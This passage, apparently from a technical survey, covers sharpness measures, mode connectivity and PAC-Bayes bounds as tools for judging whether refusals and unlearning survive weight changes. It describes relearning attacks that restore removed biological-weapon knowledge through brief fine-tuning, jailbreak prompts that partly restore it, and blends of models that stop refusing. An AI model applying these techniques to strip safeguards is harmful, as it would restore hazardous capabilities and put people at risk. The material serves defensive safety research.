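The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x.

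If we train the network on one example, with input 1 and target 1, using the loss ½(ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. At such a pair, the second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and a² + b².

| a | b | Output for input 1 | Largest eigenvalue | Typical output error from noise with σ = 0.001 |
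|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

The three networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalize equally well, and raw sharpness cannot explain how well a network generalizes.

The objection is weaker when we want to know what happens if the weights change. The last column of the table shows a real difference between the three networks, because a small error in b matters a lot when a is 100. Watts and colleagues similarly argue that sharp minima in trained models are vulnerable to later changes whatever the task. However, this assumes that the change has a fixed absolute size. Many 4-bit methods fit the grid spacing to the size of the weights in each block, so larger weights get larger errors. If every weight moves by up to 5 percent of its own value, the three networks are equally robust.

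One reply to Dinh and colleagues was adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. It builds in that relative scale by measuring each weight's perturbation as a fraction of the weight. If a changes by a fraction u and b by a fraction v, the output becomes (1 + u)(1 + v) in all three rows, so the largest eigenvalue with respect to u and v is always 2.

Other replies measure distance by the change in a model's output probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix from the previous section. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits Jang and colleagues (2022) with a measure of this kind that stays the same when a ReLU network is rescaled. It also describes a more general result from Kristiadi and colleagues (2023), who showed that sharpness need not depend on the coordinates used for the weights, provided that the rule for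 measuring distance is explicit and changes with the coordinates.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers sharpness together with the size of the weights, since a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. But in the two-weight network, the sharpness and the squared length of the weights both equal a² + b², so they rise together. Minimizing their sum selects a = b = 1 as the best solution, but the sum still changes under rescaling.

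### Does sharpness predict generalization?

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions of adaptive sharpness, a normalized measure, on image classifiers and language models. Even these did not correlate well with generalization overall. They correlated with training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and those settings could help or hurt generalization depending on the setup. In several cases, the sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

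*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes that the spread of the eigenvalues matters more than their size. It divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ and takes the negative of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are distributed. For entropy of order 2, this is

Rényi sharpness = log of the sum of pᵢ².

In the example with a million weights, the sharp direction has a share of one half, and the measure is about −1.4. If all the eigenvalues were equal, the measure would be −13.8, which counts as much flatter. Rescaling a single layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian by the same factor, so the shares and the measure stay the same.

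The paper reports that this measure correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than other sharpness measures did, including for an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. But entropy can be computed at many orders, and the reported figures use whichever order gave the highest correlation. That choice favors the new measure unless its advantage also holds on models that weren't used to choose the order.

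Rényi sharpness is also a poor guide to damage from changed weights. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 would make any small perturbation from a minimum 100 times as damaging, but Rényi sharpness would stay the same because each eigenvalue's share of the total would not change. Relying only on these shares protects the measure from the rescaling objection, but it also leaves out the size of the damage, which an evaluator would need.

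Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen pairs of measures in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, each combining a form of sharpness with a form of model complexity. Well-chosen pairs explained generalization well in a range of settings, but their success depended substantially on the size of the perturbation used to define sharpness. Some failures remained, and the researchers could not say whether explaining them requires better measurements or an additional factor. Flatness alone is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well on new prompts, and only tests that change the weights can justify using it as a safety method.

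### Unlearning that resists relearning

Developers use unlearning to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker with the weights can often recover much of the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of it. Fan and colleagues call this a relearning attack.

They treat unlearning as a contest between the developer and an attacker who can move the weights by up to ρ:

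minimize over θ: the maximum of ℓ_f(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, plus λℓ_r(θ).

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it has kept its other abilities, and λ balances the two losses. The attacker's move δ applies only to the forget loss, and SAM's uphill step approximates δ.

Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, using the biology questions from WMDP. They began with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. They then added SAM in one version and random Gaussian noise, with no uphill step, in another. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions each model answered correctly before and after relearning, so lower is better.

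| Attack | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63 | 55 | 59 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63 | 41 | 58 |

Guessing would score 25 percent. SAM helped against every attack, and it helped most when the attacker trained repeatedly on only 20 examples. Random noise gave much less protection in that case, as one would expect if relearning follows a few directions that noise rarely samples. But a single pass over 60 examples still brought the SAM model back to 55 percent.

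Adding SAM to NPO reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 44 to 42 percent. Another unlearning method, RMU, kept a score of 57 percent but was less resistant to relearning than NPO with SAM.

SAM used a radius of 0.01. In a sensitivity test, a radius of 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. If relearning moves Zephyr's weights about as far as the 0.071 that Chen and colleagues measured for harmful fine-tuning, they end up well outside the ball that SAM trained on. The improvement would then depend on the flat region extending beyond the radius used in training.

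The protection also extended to other attacks. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated news articles, math problems or film reviews, the SAM version kept more of its unlearning than plain NPO did. Automatically generated jailbreak prompts partly restored the knowledge in the plain version but restored none of it in the SAM version. One likely reason is that SAM training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer much more than plain NPO, which had barely changed them.

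Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used a similar method to stop image-reading models from describing objects that are not in the picture. The original LLaVA-v1.5-7B made this mistake in 49.4 percent of captions. An earlier unlearning method, EFUF, lowered the rate to 41.8 percent, but relearning on 140 samples brought it back to 48.9 percent. With the sharpness-aware method, the rate was 34.4 percent before relearning and 34.6 percent after. The method protected a second model, mPLUG-Owl-7B, only partly. The same relearning raised its error rate from 37.3 to 45.8 percent, compared with a rise from 43.6 to 59.1 percent with EFUF.

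### Training under Gaussian noise

Chen and colleagues aimed directly at average-case flatness. Their Gaussian-augmented optimizer adds fresh noise to the weights for each training example, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies it to the clean ones. It therefore minimizes

average of L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) × trace of H,

and it needs only one gradient per example, half as many as SAM.

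They used it with σ = 0.01 to pre-train a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca in the ordinary way. They compared it with a copy pre-trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the noise-trained model was slightly worse on held-out web text, with a loss of 2.97 against 2.94. Afterward it was better, with a loss of 3.37 against 3.49. Fine-tuning raised its loss by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, the noise-trained model scored higher on three of six benchmarks and lower on the other three.

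The previous section compared random noise with fine-tuning on C4 for an ordinary GPT-2 model. The same experiments included models pre-trained with SAM or with Gaussian noise. The table shows the loss on the original kind of text after fine-tuning on C4 moved the weights a given distance. The last column shows the loss after random noise instead of fine-tuning.

| Pre-training method | No change | Moved 0.56 | Moved 1.1 | Moved 2.3 | Moved 3.9 | Noise with σ = 0.035 |
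|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.51 | 4.90 | 7.13 | 8.53 | 7.41 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 3.26 | 4.47 | 8.26 | 5.01 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.11 | 3.15 | 3.37 | 4.55 | 6.69 | 3.52 |

Both methods greatly reduced the damage. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise training preserves old abilities best, but SAM gave the lower loss up to a distance of 2.3, and the noise-trained model was ahead only at the longest distance shown. Although the noise-trained model had a large lead under random noise, it was not the best choice for short fine-tuning runs. A developer whose users will make small updates might prefer SAM, if doubling the training compute is acceptable.

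The Alpaca results are harder to interpret because one set of AdamW losses may be a copying error. AdamW appears to beat noise training at distances up to 2.3, but its listed losses are almost identical to those in its random-noise results, and both sets end at 7.41.

### Flatter pre-training on a larger scale

Watts and colleagues tested SAM in pre-training more widely, with over 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on models of 20 to 150 million weights. They compared models that had learned the new task equally well, because a model can avoid forgetting simply by learning less. For a model with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the original loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pre-training and by 0.1 after pre-training with SAM.

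They also measured κ and found that SAM had lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning direction. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, especially for models trained on the most text with AdamW. Its estimate was a rough upper limit in these experiments, but isn't guaranteed to be one elsewhere.

Using SAM only for the final part of pre-training, while the learning rate falls, kept much of the benefit and added about 10 percent to the training compute instead of 100. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more, once with the standard recipe and once with SAM. The SAM model's average benchmark score was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 40 percent less performance when they rounded its weights to 4 bits, and between 22 and 35 percent less after fine-tuning on two math datasets and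 one of general instructions. They contradict themselves about a fourth dataset, on music, describing the SAM model as more robust there too in the results section but writing in the conclusion that SAM did not reduce forgetting.

None of these experiments measured refusals. Since developers usually train refusal after pre-training, a flat pre-training loss does not by itself show that a model's later safety training will survive an update.

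### Does longer pre-training make a model more fragile?

Two groups reached opposite conclusions about how long pre-training affects a model's tolerance of noise. Chen and colleagues report that the basin around their 127-million-weight model gradually widened during pre-training. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss has mostly stopped improving may still make a model more robust. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that sensitivity to noise grew with every increase in training.

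Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added noise to the weights in proportion to the spread of each weight's initial random values, then measured how much perplexity, the exponential of the loss, increased. At any fixed noise level, perplexity rose more in models trained on more text. They found the same trend when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate.

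The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, a public model. It kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion did up to 3 percent worse on a test of instruction following than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Across the tests, the 3-trillion version did about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. An OLMo model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

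The trend holds for the loss too, so the choice of perplexity does not explain it. When noise raises the loss by Δ, perplexity rises by P(e^Δ − 1), where P is the perplexity without noise. P fell during training, so the rise in perplexity could grow only if Δ grew too.

But the two groups may mean different things by a wide basin. Suppose that noise raises the loss of an early version of a model from 4.0 to 4.5, and the same noise raises the loss of a later, better-trained version from 3.0 to 4.0. The later version is twice as sensitive but still has the lower loss under noise, so the region in which its loss stays below 4.5 may well be wider. Springer and colleagues found that the perplexity of their noisy models fell early in training, because the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, and later rose again. Chen and colleagues show the widening only in a figure without numbers,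 so it is unclear whether their model became less sensitive to noise or only started from a lower loss.

Training length is another likely reason. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommend about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues describe their training as eight times that amount, or 160 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues trained their featured 30-million-weight model on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight. Chen and colleagues therefore saw the widening near the short end of the range in which Springer and colleagues found growing sensitivity, though they also mention a longer run of 300,000 steps, which would be about 1,200 tokens per weight. Training length could also explain why the larger OLMo model did not show the decline. At 3 trillion tokens, it had been trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

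The learning rate may affect sharpness more than the amount of training text does. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. When λ is above 2/η, that distance grows and training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore keeps the largest eigenvalue near or below 2,000, while a rate of 0.0001 allows it to reach about 20,000. Developers train language models with more complicated optimizers, so the rule applies only loosely, but it predicts that models will get sharper as the learning rate is lowered toward the end of training.

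Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for this pattern in five public models. They estimated sharpness by measuring how much Gaussian noise in the weights changed each model's predictions. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of training, sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose sharply when the rate began to fall. From that point on, SmolLM3 also forgot much more when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

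Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they varied the learning rate directly. In models with 60 million weights, a higher peak rate reduced forgetting, even when it made the model worse before fine-tuning. Shortening the decline in the learning rate at the end of training also reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but 5 percent, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

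This does not make the findings of Springer and colleagues an artifact, because the learning rate fell to zero in every run of their controlled experiments. But a longer run spends more steps at low rates, which could give sharpness more time to grow. Chen and colleagues used the standard settings of NanoGPT, a public training program, which spread the decline in the learning rate over 600,000 steps. If they kept that schedule, the rate had barely changed by step 40,000.

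The evidence for growing fragility is the stronger of the two, at least for small models trained on thousands of tokens per weight. Watts and colleagues found the same trend with 4-bit rounding, which became much more damaging as training went on. To separate the effect of more text from that of a lower learning rate, researchers would need to train models for different lengths of time at one constant rate and measure the rise in loss at the same σ. The stretches of constant learning rate in training Apertus and SmolLM3 come closest to this test, and more text alone made little difference there.

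## Paths between models that perform equally well

Sharpness describes the loss around one model. Researchers can also measure the loss along a path between two trained models. If the loss stays low along the whole path, both models lie in one connected region of low-loss weights, even if they are too far apart for a test of one model's neighborhood to include the other.

### Loss barriers and curved paths

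The simplest path is the straight line θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t running from 0 to 1. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as the most by which the loss on this line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its two ends:

barrier = maximum over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)].

If the two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and the midpoint has a loss of 3.0, the barrier is at least 0.9. When the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected. Mode connectivity is the broader term, covering any low-loss path between two trained models, straight or curved. A "mode" is a low-loss setting of the weights that training has reached.

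In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On the straight line between the weights of two trained VGG-16 networks, the test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90 percent, the same as guessing among its ten classes. For two newer designs, the worst errors on the line were 80 and 66 percent.

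They then replaced the line with two straight segments that meet at a third setting, θ_C. The ends stay fixed and only the bend is trained:

1. Pick a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights at that point on the path.
2. Compute the gradient of the training loss there.
3. Move θ_C in the direction that lowers the loss at that point, and repeat.

The method minimizes the average loss along the path, so a short stretch of high loss could in principle remain. In a 164-layer network trained on 100 classes of images, both the training loss and the test error stayed nearly constant along the whole path. The path is not unique. For one pair of VGG-16 networks separated by a distance of 50 in weight space, two runs of the method placed the bend at points 29.6 apart.

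Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently searched for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. Their method, which comes from the study of molecules, starts with a chain of points on the straight line between the two models. It moves each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that points near a peak do not slide back toward the ends. Where the loss between two points is still high, it adds more points.

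Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each design. Along the final paths between networks, the training loss stayed close to its value at the ends, while the test error rose slightly. The networks did differ from one another, since no two of the more advanced ones shared more than 70 percent of their misclassified images. The researchers concluded that trained networks are better pictured as points in one connected low-loss region than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

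### Why the order of neurons matters

A straight line can have a high barrier even between two networks that compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = b₁ max(0, a₁x) + b₂ max(0, a₂x),

that should output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. Network A has a = (1, −1) and b = (1, 1), so its first neuron handles the positive input and its second the negative one. Network B has a = (−1, 1) and the same b, so the neurons have swapped jobs. Both networks have zero loss. At their midpoint a = (0, 0), the output is 0 for both inputs, and the mean squared error is 1. Listing B's neurons in the opposite order turns it into A, and the barrier disappears.

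Without reordering, even a curved path must cross a barrier here. To get from 1 to −1, a₁ must pass through zero, where the first neuron contributes nothing. The second neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the error there is at least 0.5.

A spare third neuron solves the problem. While its output weight is zero, its input weight can change to 1 without affecting the output. Its output weight can then grow as the first neuron's shrinks to zero, so that the third neuron gradually replaces the first. The first neuron's input weight can now move to −1, and the first can replace the second in the same way. The second can then move to 1 and replace the third. The loss stays at zero throughout. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result of this kind, in which adding one neuron per layer connects all the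 reordered copies of a minimal network. This is one reason to expect curved low-loss paths in large networks, which have many spare neurons.

### How the two models are related

**Models that share a checkpoint.** A developer can train one network briefly, copy it, and finish training the copies separately. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2019) studied this case. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), it found that sharing the first stage of training was enough for large image networks to end up linearly connected. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights are often linearly connected too, which helps explain why merging by averaging can work. Merging can fail when the copies learn different tasks, as it did with two Gemma-3-1B models.

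**Models aligned by reordering.** Entezari and colleagues conjectured that all solutions ordinary training finds are linearly connected once their neurons are in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) with three methods for finding a good order. In seconds to minutes, they could connect large image networks with no loss barrier, but not networks with few neurons per layer.

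Most of the evidence is about pairs of networks. Reordering the neurons of networks B and C so that each connects to network A does not guarantee that B and C connect to each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls the pairwise property weak connectivity. It gives early evidence that a stronger version may hold under some conditions, since barriers among three networks shrank as the networks got wider.

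The hardest case is connecting **independently trained models without reordering their neurons**, and the 2018 evidence that this is possible is weaker than it first appeared. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. The resulting networks were closely related, with cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98 in every layer. When Tian and colleagues changed the seed and tried to connect the new network to one of the originals, the training loss on the path peaked above 1.15, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network.

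A default setting does not prove which seeds the original experiments used, and the paper says the starting weights were different. The endpoints also can't have been trivially close, because the straight line between them passed through networks that performed no better than guessing. But the failed attempt is a reason for caution, though it involved only one pair.

Tian and colleagues also reran the method of Draxler and colleagues four times and got peak losses between 0.52 and 1.65, far above the 0.03 originally reported for a similar network. Part of the difference may be that Draxler and colleagues, who knew single runs could get stuck, replaced bad paths with routes through other networks.

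Tian and colleagues' own method moves a few layers at a time toward the destination. After each small move, it rescales the weights to keep their original spread and retrains the network until the loss is low again. They tested it on at least ten pairs of networks for each of the three main designs, and the training loss always stayed below 0.1. With extra tuning, they kept it below 0.006 on one path. These are the strongest results for independently trained classifiers, but building a path between two 18-layer networks took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes over the data, compared with 30 to train each network.

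### Transformers, optimizers and generative models

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. If a developer rotates that vector and makes the matching change to every weight matrix that uses it, the model's answers stay the same. Two transformers can therefore differ by a rotation as well as by the order of their neurons, so reordering neurons is not enough to align them.

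Theus and colleagues trained the reorderings and rotations directly to lower the loss of blended models near the midpoint. The table shows the barriers between independently trained models.

| Alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 is still substantial for a language model. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced it by combining this alignment with the one-bend path of Garipov and colleagues. Across five text datasets, barriers between aligned models trained with AdamW were 0.26 to 0.45 along straight lines and 0.04 to 0.06 along paths with a bend.

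They also connected models trained with AdamW to models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that produces differently structured weight matrices. Along one path, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. The stable rank of a weight matrix, which measures how evenly its effect is spread over different directions, rose from 61 to 140. The path therefore passed through models whose internal structure differed from both endpoints. Low-loss paths do not always exist in small networks. For a network with two hidden neurons and a specially built dataset, Zhang and colleagues proved that every path between the solutions the two optimizers favor must reach a loss of at least 0.5.

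Straight-line connections may become rarer as models and datasets grow. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reliably found them when only a transformer's first attention layer was retrained and everything else was frozen. When whole 12-layer models were retrained from new random weights, it found none on ImageNet or on three large text collections, despite trying many alignments and seeds. The paper stresses that such connections could still exist, since nobody can verify that an alignment is the best possible.

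*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) adapted the layer-by-layer method to a model that generates pictures of flowers and another that matches pictures to captions. Training loss along the paths stayed below 0.04 for the flower model and below 0.09 for the matching model. With a version of the 2018 chain method, the matching model's loss had peaked at 6.69.

All these models are small by current standards. The largest language models that Zhang and colleagues connected had about 50 million weights, and Tran and colleagues' models had 12 layers, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Researchers have tested straight lines between related models with 7 to 12 billion weights, but there is no comparable evidence that independently trained models of that size are connected.

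### What a low-loss path says about behavior

Two models can reach the same loss by different strategies. Zhao and colleagues describe two studies that link such differences to barriers between models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) found that language models separated by a barrier generalized to new data in different ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana et al., 2023) found that a lack of linear connectivity between two models indicates that they rely on different attributes of the input.

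*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes it as proved that models which cannot be linearly connected work by dissimilar mechanisms. This can be true only after the models are aligned, because the two-neuron networks above compute exactly the same function even though there is a barrier between them.

The reverse does not follow. Suppose a simple model decides whether to refuse a request by computing

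score = w₁a + w₂b,

where a is 1 if the content is harmful, b is 1 if the wording is blunt, and the model refuses when the score is above 0.5. In the training data, every harmful request is blunt and every harmless one is polite, so a always equals b. A model with w = (1, 0) judges by content, and one with w = (0, 1) judges by wording. Every blend of the two has w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the training loss is zero along the whole line. But for a harmful request in polite wording, the score is 1 − t. The blends refuse it up to the midpoint and comply from there on, with no change in the loss.

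A curved path between models with different strategies shows even less about their similarity, because the path was trained to keep the loss low. It does show that the models lie in the same connected low-loss region, and that a model could change from one strategy to the other without a noticeable rise in training loss.

Experiments have found that models can change along these paths. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a second network farther along the path. Once the second network was 40 percent of the way along, this worked as well as averaging the predictions of the two endpoints, which suggests that the predictions had already changed considerably. Yao and colleagues studied a path between picture generators and found that the test loss reached 0.15 while the training loss stayed near 0.03. They also generated 1,000 pictures at each of 41 points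 and found that quality was generally worse in the middle than at the ends.

The change can also be an improvement. Zhang and colleagues' blends of AdamW-trained and Muon-trained models had lower loss on unfamiliar text than a weighted average of the two endpoints' losses would predict. A flat loss does not show that refusals are preserved, so an evaluator who cares about refusals has to measure them along the path.

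### Interpolation as a safety test

Peng and colleagues interpolated between LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat and found a stretch around the chat model where refusals held steady, which led them to the safety basin. The two models expect different prompt formats, so a change in the score could have come from the format instead of the weights. The researchers therefore ran the test in both the chat format and plain text. The chat model was much safer than the base model with either format.

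Such a test is useful in practice because it shows how refusals change when a developer blends some of the base model back into the chat model. Each format requires about 1,600 answers, which is feasible even for a large model.

The points in between remain untested, and for large networks nobody has a useful bound on how fast the score can change there. Draxler and colleagues had the same problem with the loss, so they sampled their paths very densely. Changes in a refusal score are even harder to bound, because a tiny change in the weights can turn a refusal into a compliant answer.

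The path also tells us almost nothing about the loss at weights to either side. For example, if the loss for two weights x and y is 5,000y², it is zero everywhere on the line y = 0, but a sideways step of 0.03 raises it to 4.5. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional low-loss regions joining many models, built from simplexes, which generalize triangles to more dimensions. But a simplex with ten corners has only nine dimensions, which still leaves millions of directions untested in a typical network.

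One unsafe blend on the straight line between two models rules out a safety certificate for every ball or box that contains both models, because any such region also contains the whole line. It also limits the radius that anyone could certify around either model. For example, fine-tuning on Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B a distance of 3.14. If a blend a quarter of the way from the original model to the fine-tuned one were unsafe, no ball of radius 0.79 or more around the original could be certified.

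## PAC-Bayes bounds and what they average over

Flat regions and low-loss paths are measured on a particular set of data. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend such measurements to new data, but for an average over many weight settings rather than for a single one. McAllester proved early results of this kind for predictors in general in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), and other researchers later applied them to neural networks with noisy weights.

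### The theorem in words and symbols

A McAllester-type bound uses two probability distributions over weight settings. The researcher chooses the prior, P, before looking at the data. The posterior, Q, can depend on the data, and researchers usually center it on the trained weights.

Suppose there are m examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future ones, and each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give the bound in this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples:

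R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2m)].

R̂(Q) is the error rate on the m examples and R(Q) is the expected error rate on new ones, both averaged over weights drawn from Q. The square-root term is the most by which R(Q) can exceed R̂(Q).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, measured in nats. If P spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 models and Q puts all of it on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The more a developer uses the data to single out particular models, the higher the divergence and the wider the gap.

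*Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that the inequality holds for every posterior Q simultaneously. The developer can therefore train in any way and choose Q afterward.

If Q is a Gaussian with center θ and standard deviation σ, drawing from it means adding random noise to every weight of the trained model. R(Q) is then the average error over a neighborhood of θ, and the theorem bounds that average. But it generalizes only from old examples to new ones. Both sides of the inequality average over the same Q, so the developer still has to estimate the noisy copies' average error on the m examples. Nobody can run every copy, so the developer tests a sample and adds a margin for sampling error.

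### What it costs to move the weights

Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with the same σ, with P centered on the weights before training, θ₀, and Q on the weights after training, θ. Their normalizing constants cancel, so for any weights w,

ln(Q(w)/P(w)) = (‖w − θ₀‖² − ‖w − θ‖²) / (2σ²).

Let Δ = θ − θ₀ be the update, and let w = θ + ε be a draw from Q. The first squared length is then ‖Δ‖² + 2Δᵀε + ‖ε‖², and the second is ‖ε‖². The ‖ε‖² terms cancel and Δᵀε averages to zero, which leaves

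KL(Q‖P) = ‖Δ‖² / (2σ²).

The number of weights does not appear. The cost depends only on how far training moved the weights compared with the noise scale.

The table applies this to a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, about the size of the Alpaca dataset, with δ = 0.05.

| Distance moved | Noise scale σ | KL in nats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 | 0.003 | 548,000 | 2.3 |
| 3.14 | 0.006 | 137,000 | 1.15 |
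| 1.37 | 0.003 | 104,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 3,500 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by a distance of 3.14. With σ = 0.003, this gives a gap of 2.3, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Doubling the noise reduces the gap only to 1.15, so the bound is still vacuous, and the model's coding score has already dropped to zero at that noise scale. With σ kept at 0.003, the developer would need more than 8 million examples to reduce the gap to 0.18.

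An update of length 0.25 has a gap of 0.18 with only 52,000 examples. If the noisy copies got 5 percent of those examples wrong, their average error on new examples would be at most about 23 percent. Madras and colleagues also use a different form of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare. With no errors in the sample, this form would reduce the gap to 0.13.

### Why the prior has to come first

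The theorem requires a prior P that does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Otherwise, a developer could center P on the trained weights, get a divergence of zero, and wrongly conclude that a badly overfitted model works well on new data. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a prior centered on the pre-trained model as the natural choice for a fine-tuned language model. A developer can also use part of the data to choose the prior and compute the bound on the rest.

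The noise scale σ is part of the prior, so the developer has to fix it in advance too. The developer can still try several values, which loosens the bound slightly. With 100 candidates, the developer computes each bound with δ/100 instead of δ, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the bound's complexity term.

In principle, the posterior can have a different noise scale, chosen after training. But if its variance is r times the prior's, each weight adds ½(r − 1 − ln r) nats to the divergence. If the posterior's σ is 1 percent smaller than the prior's, each weight adds about 0.0001 nats. For 7 billion weights, the total is about 702,000 nats, more than the whole Alpaca update adds.

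*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) attributes the failure of Gaussian bounds in deep networks to a mismatch of this kind. Each layer can amplify changes made in earlier ones, so by the paper's analysis the noise a network tolerates shrinks rapidly with depth. If the prior is wider than this noise, the divergence grows in proportion to the number of weights. Benchmark scores for the Qwen2.5 family do not show this shrinkage, since the larger models had wider basins. Even so, a developer would have to guess the right width for the prior almost exactly before seeing the data.

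### From noisy networks to LLaMA2-70B

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed useful PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks with two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. These networks had millions of weights but only tens of thousands of training examples.

Dziugaite and Roy optimized the bound, looking for a Gaussian posterior with low training error under noise and low divergence from the prior. A flat region helps because training error stays low under wider noise there, and with wider noise, the weights' distance from the prior's center adds less to the divergence. In their slides for a 2017 workshop, they describe the result as showing that the size, flatness and location of the minima found by ordinary training imply generalization.

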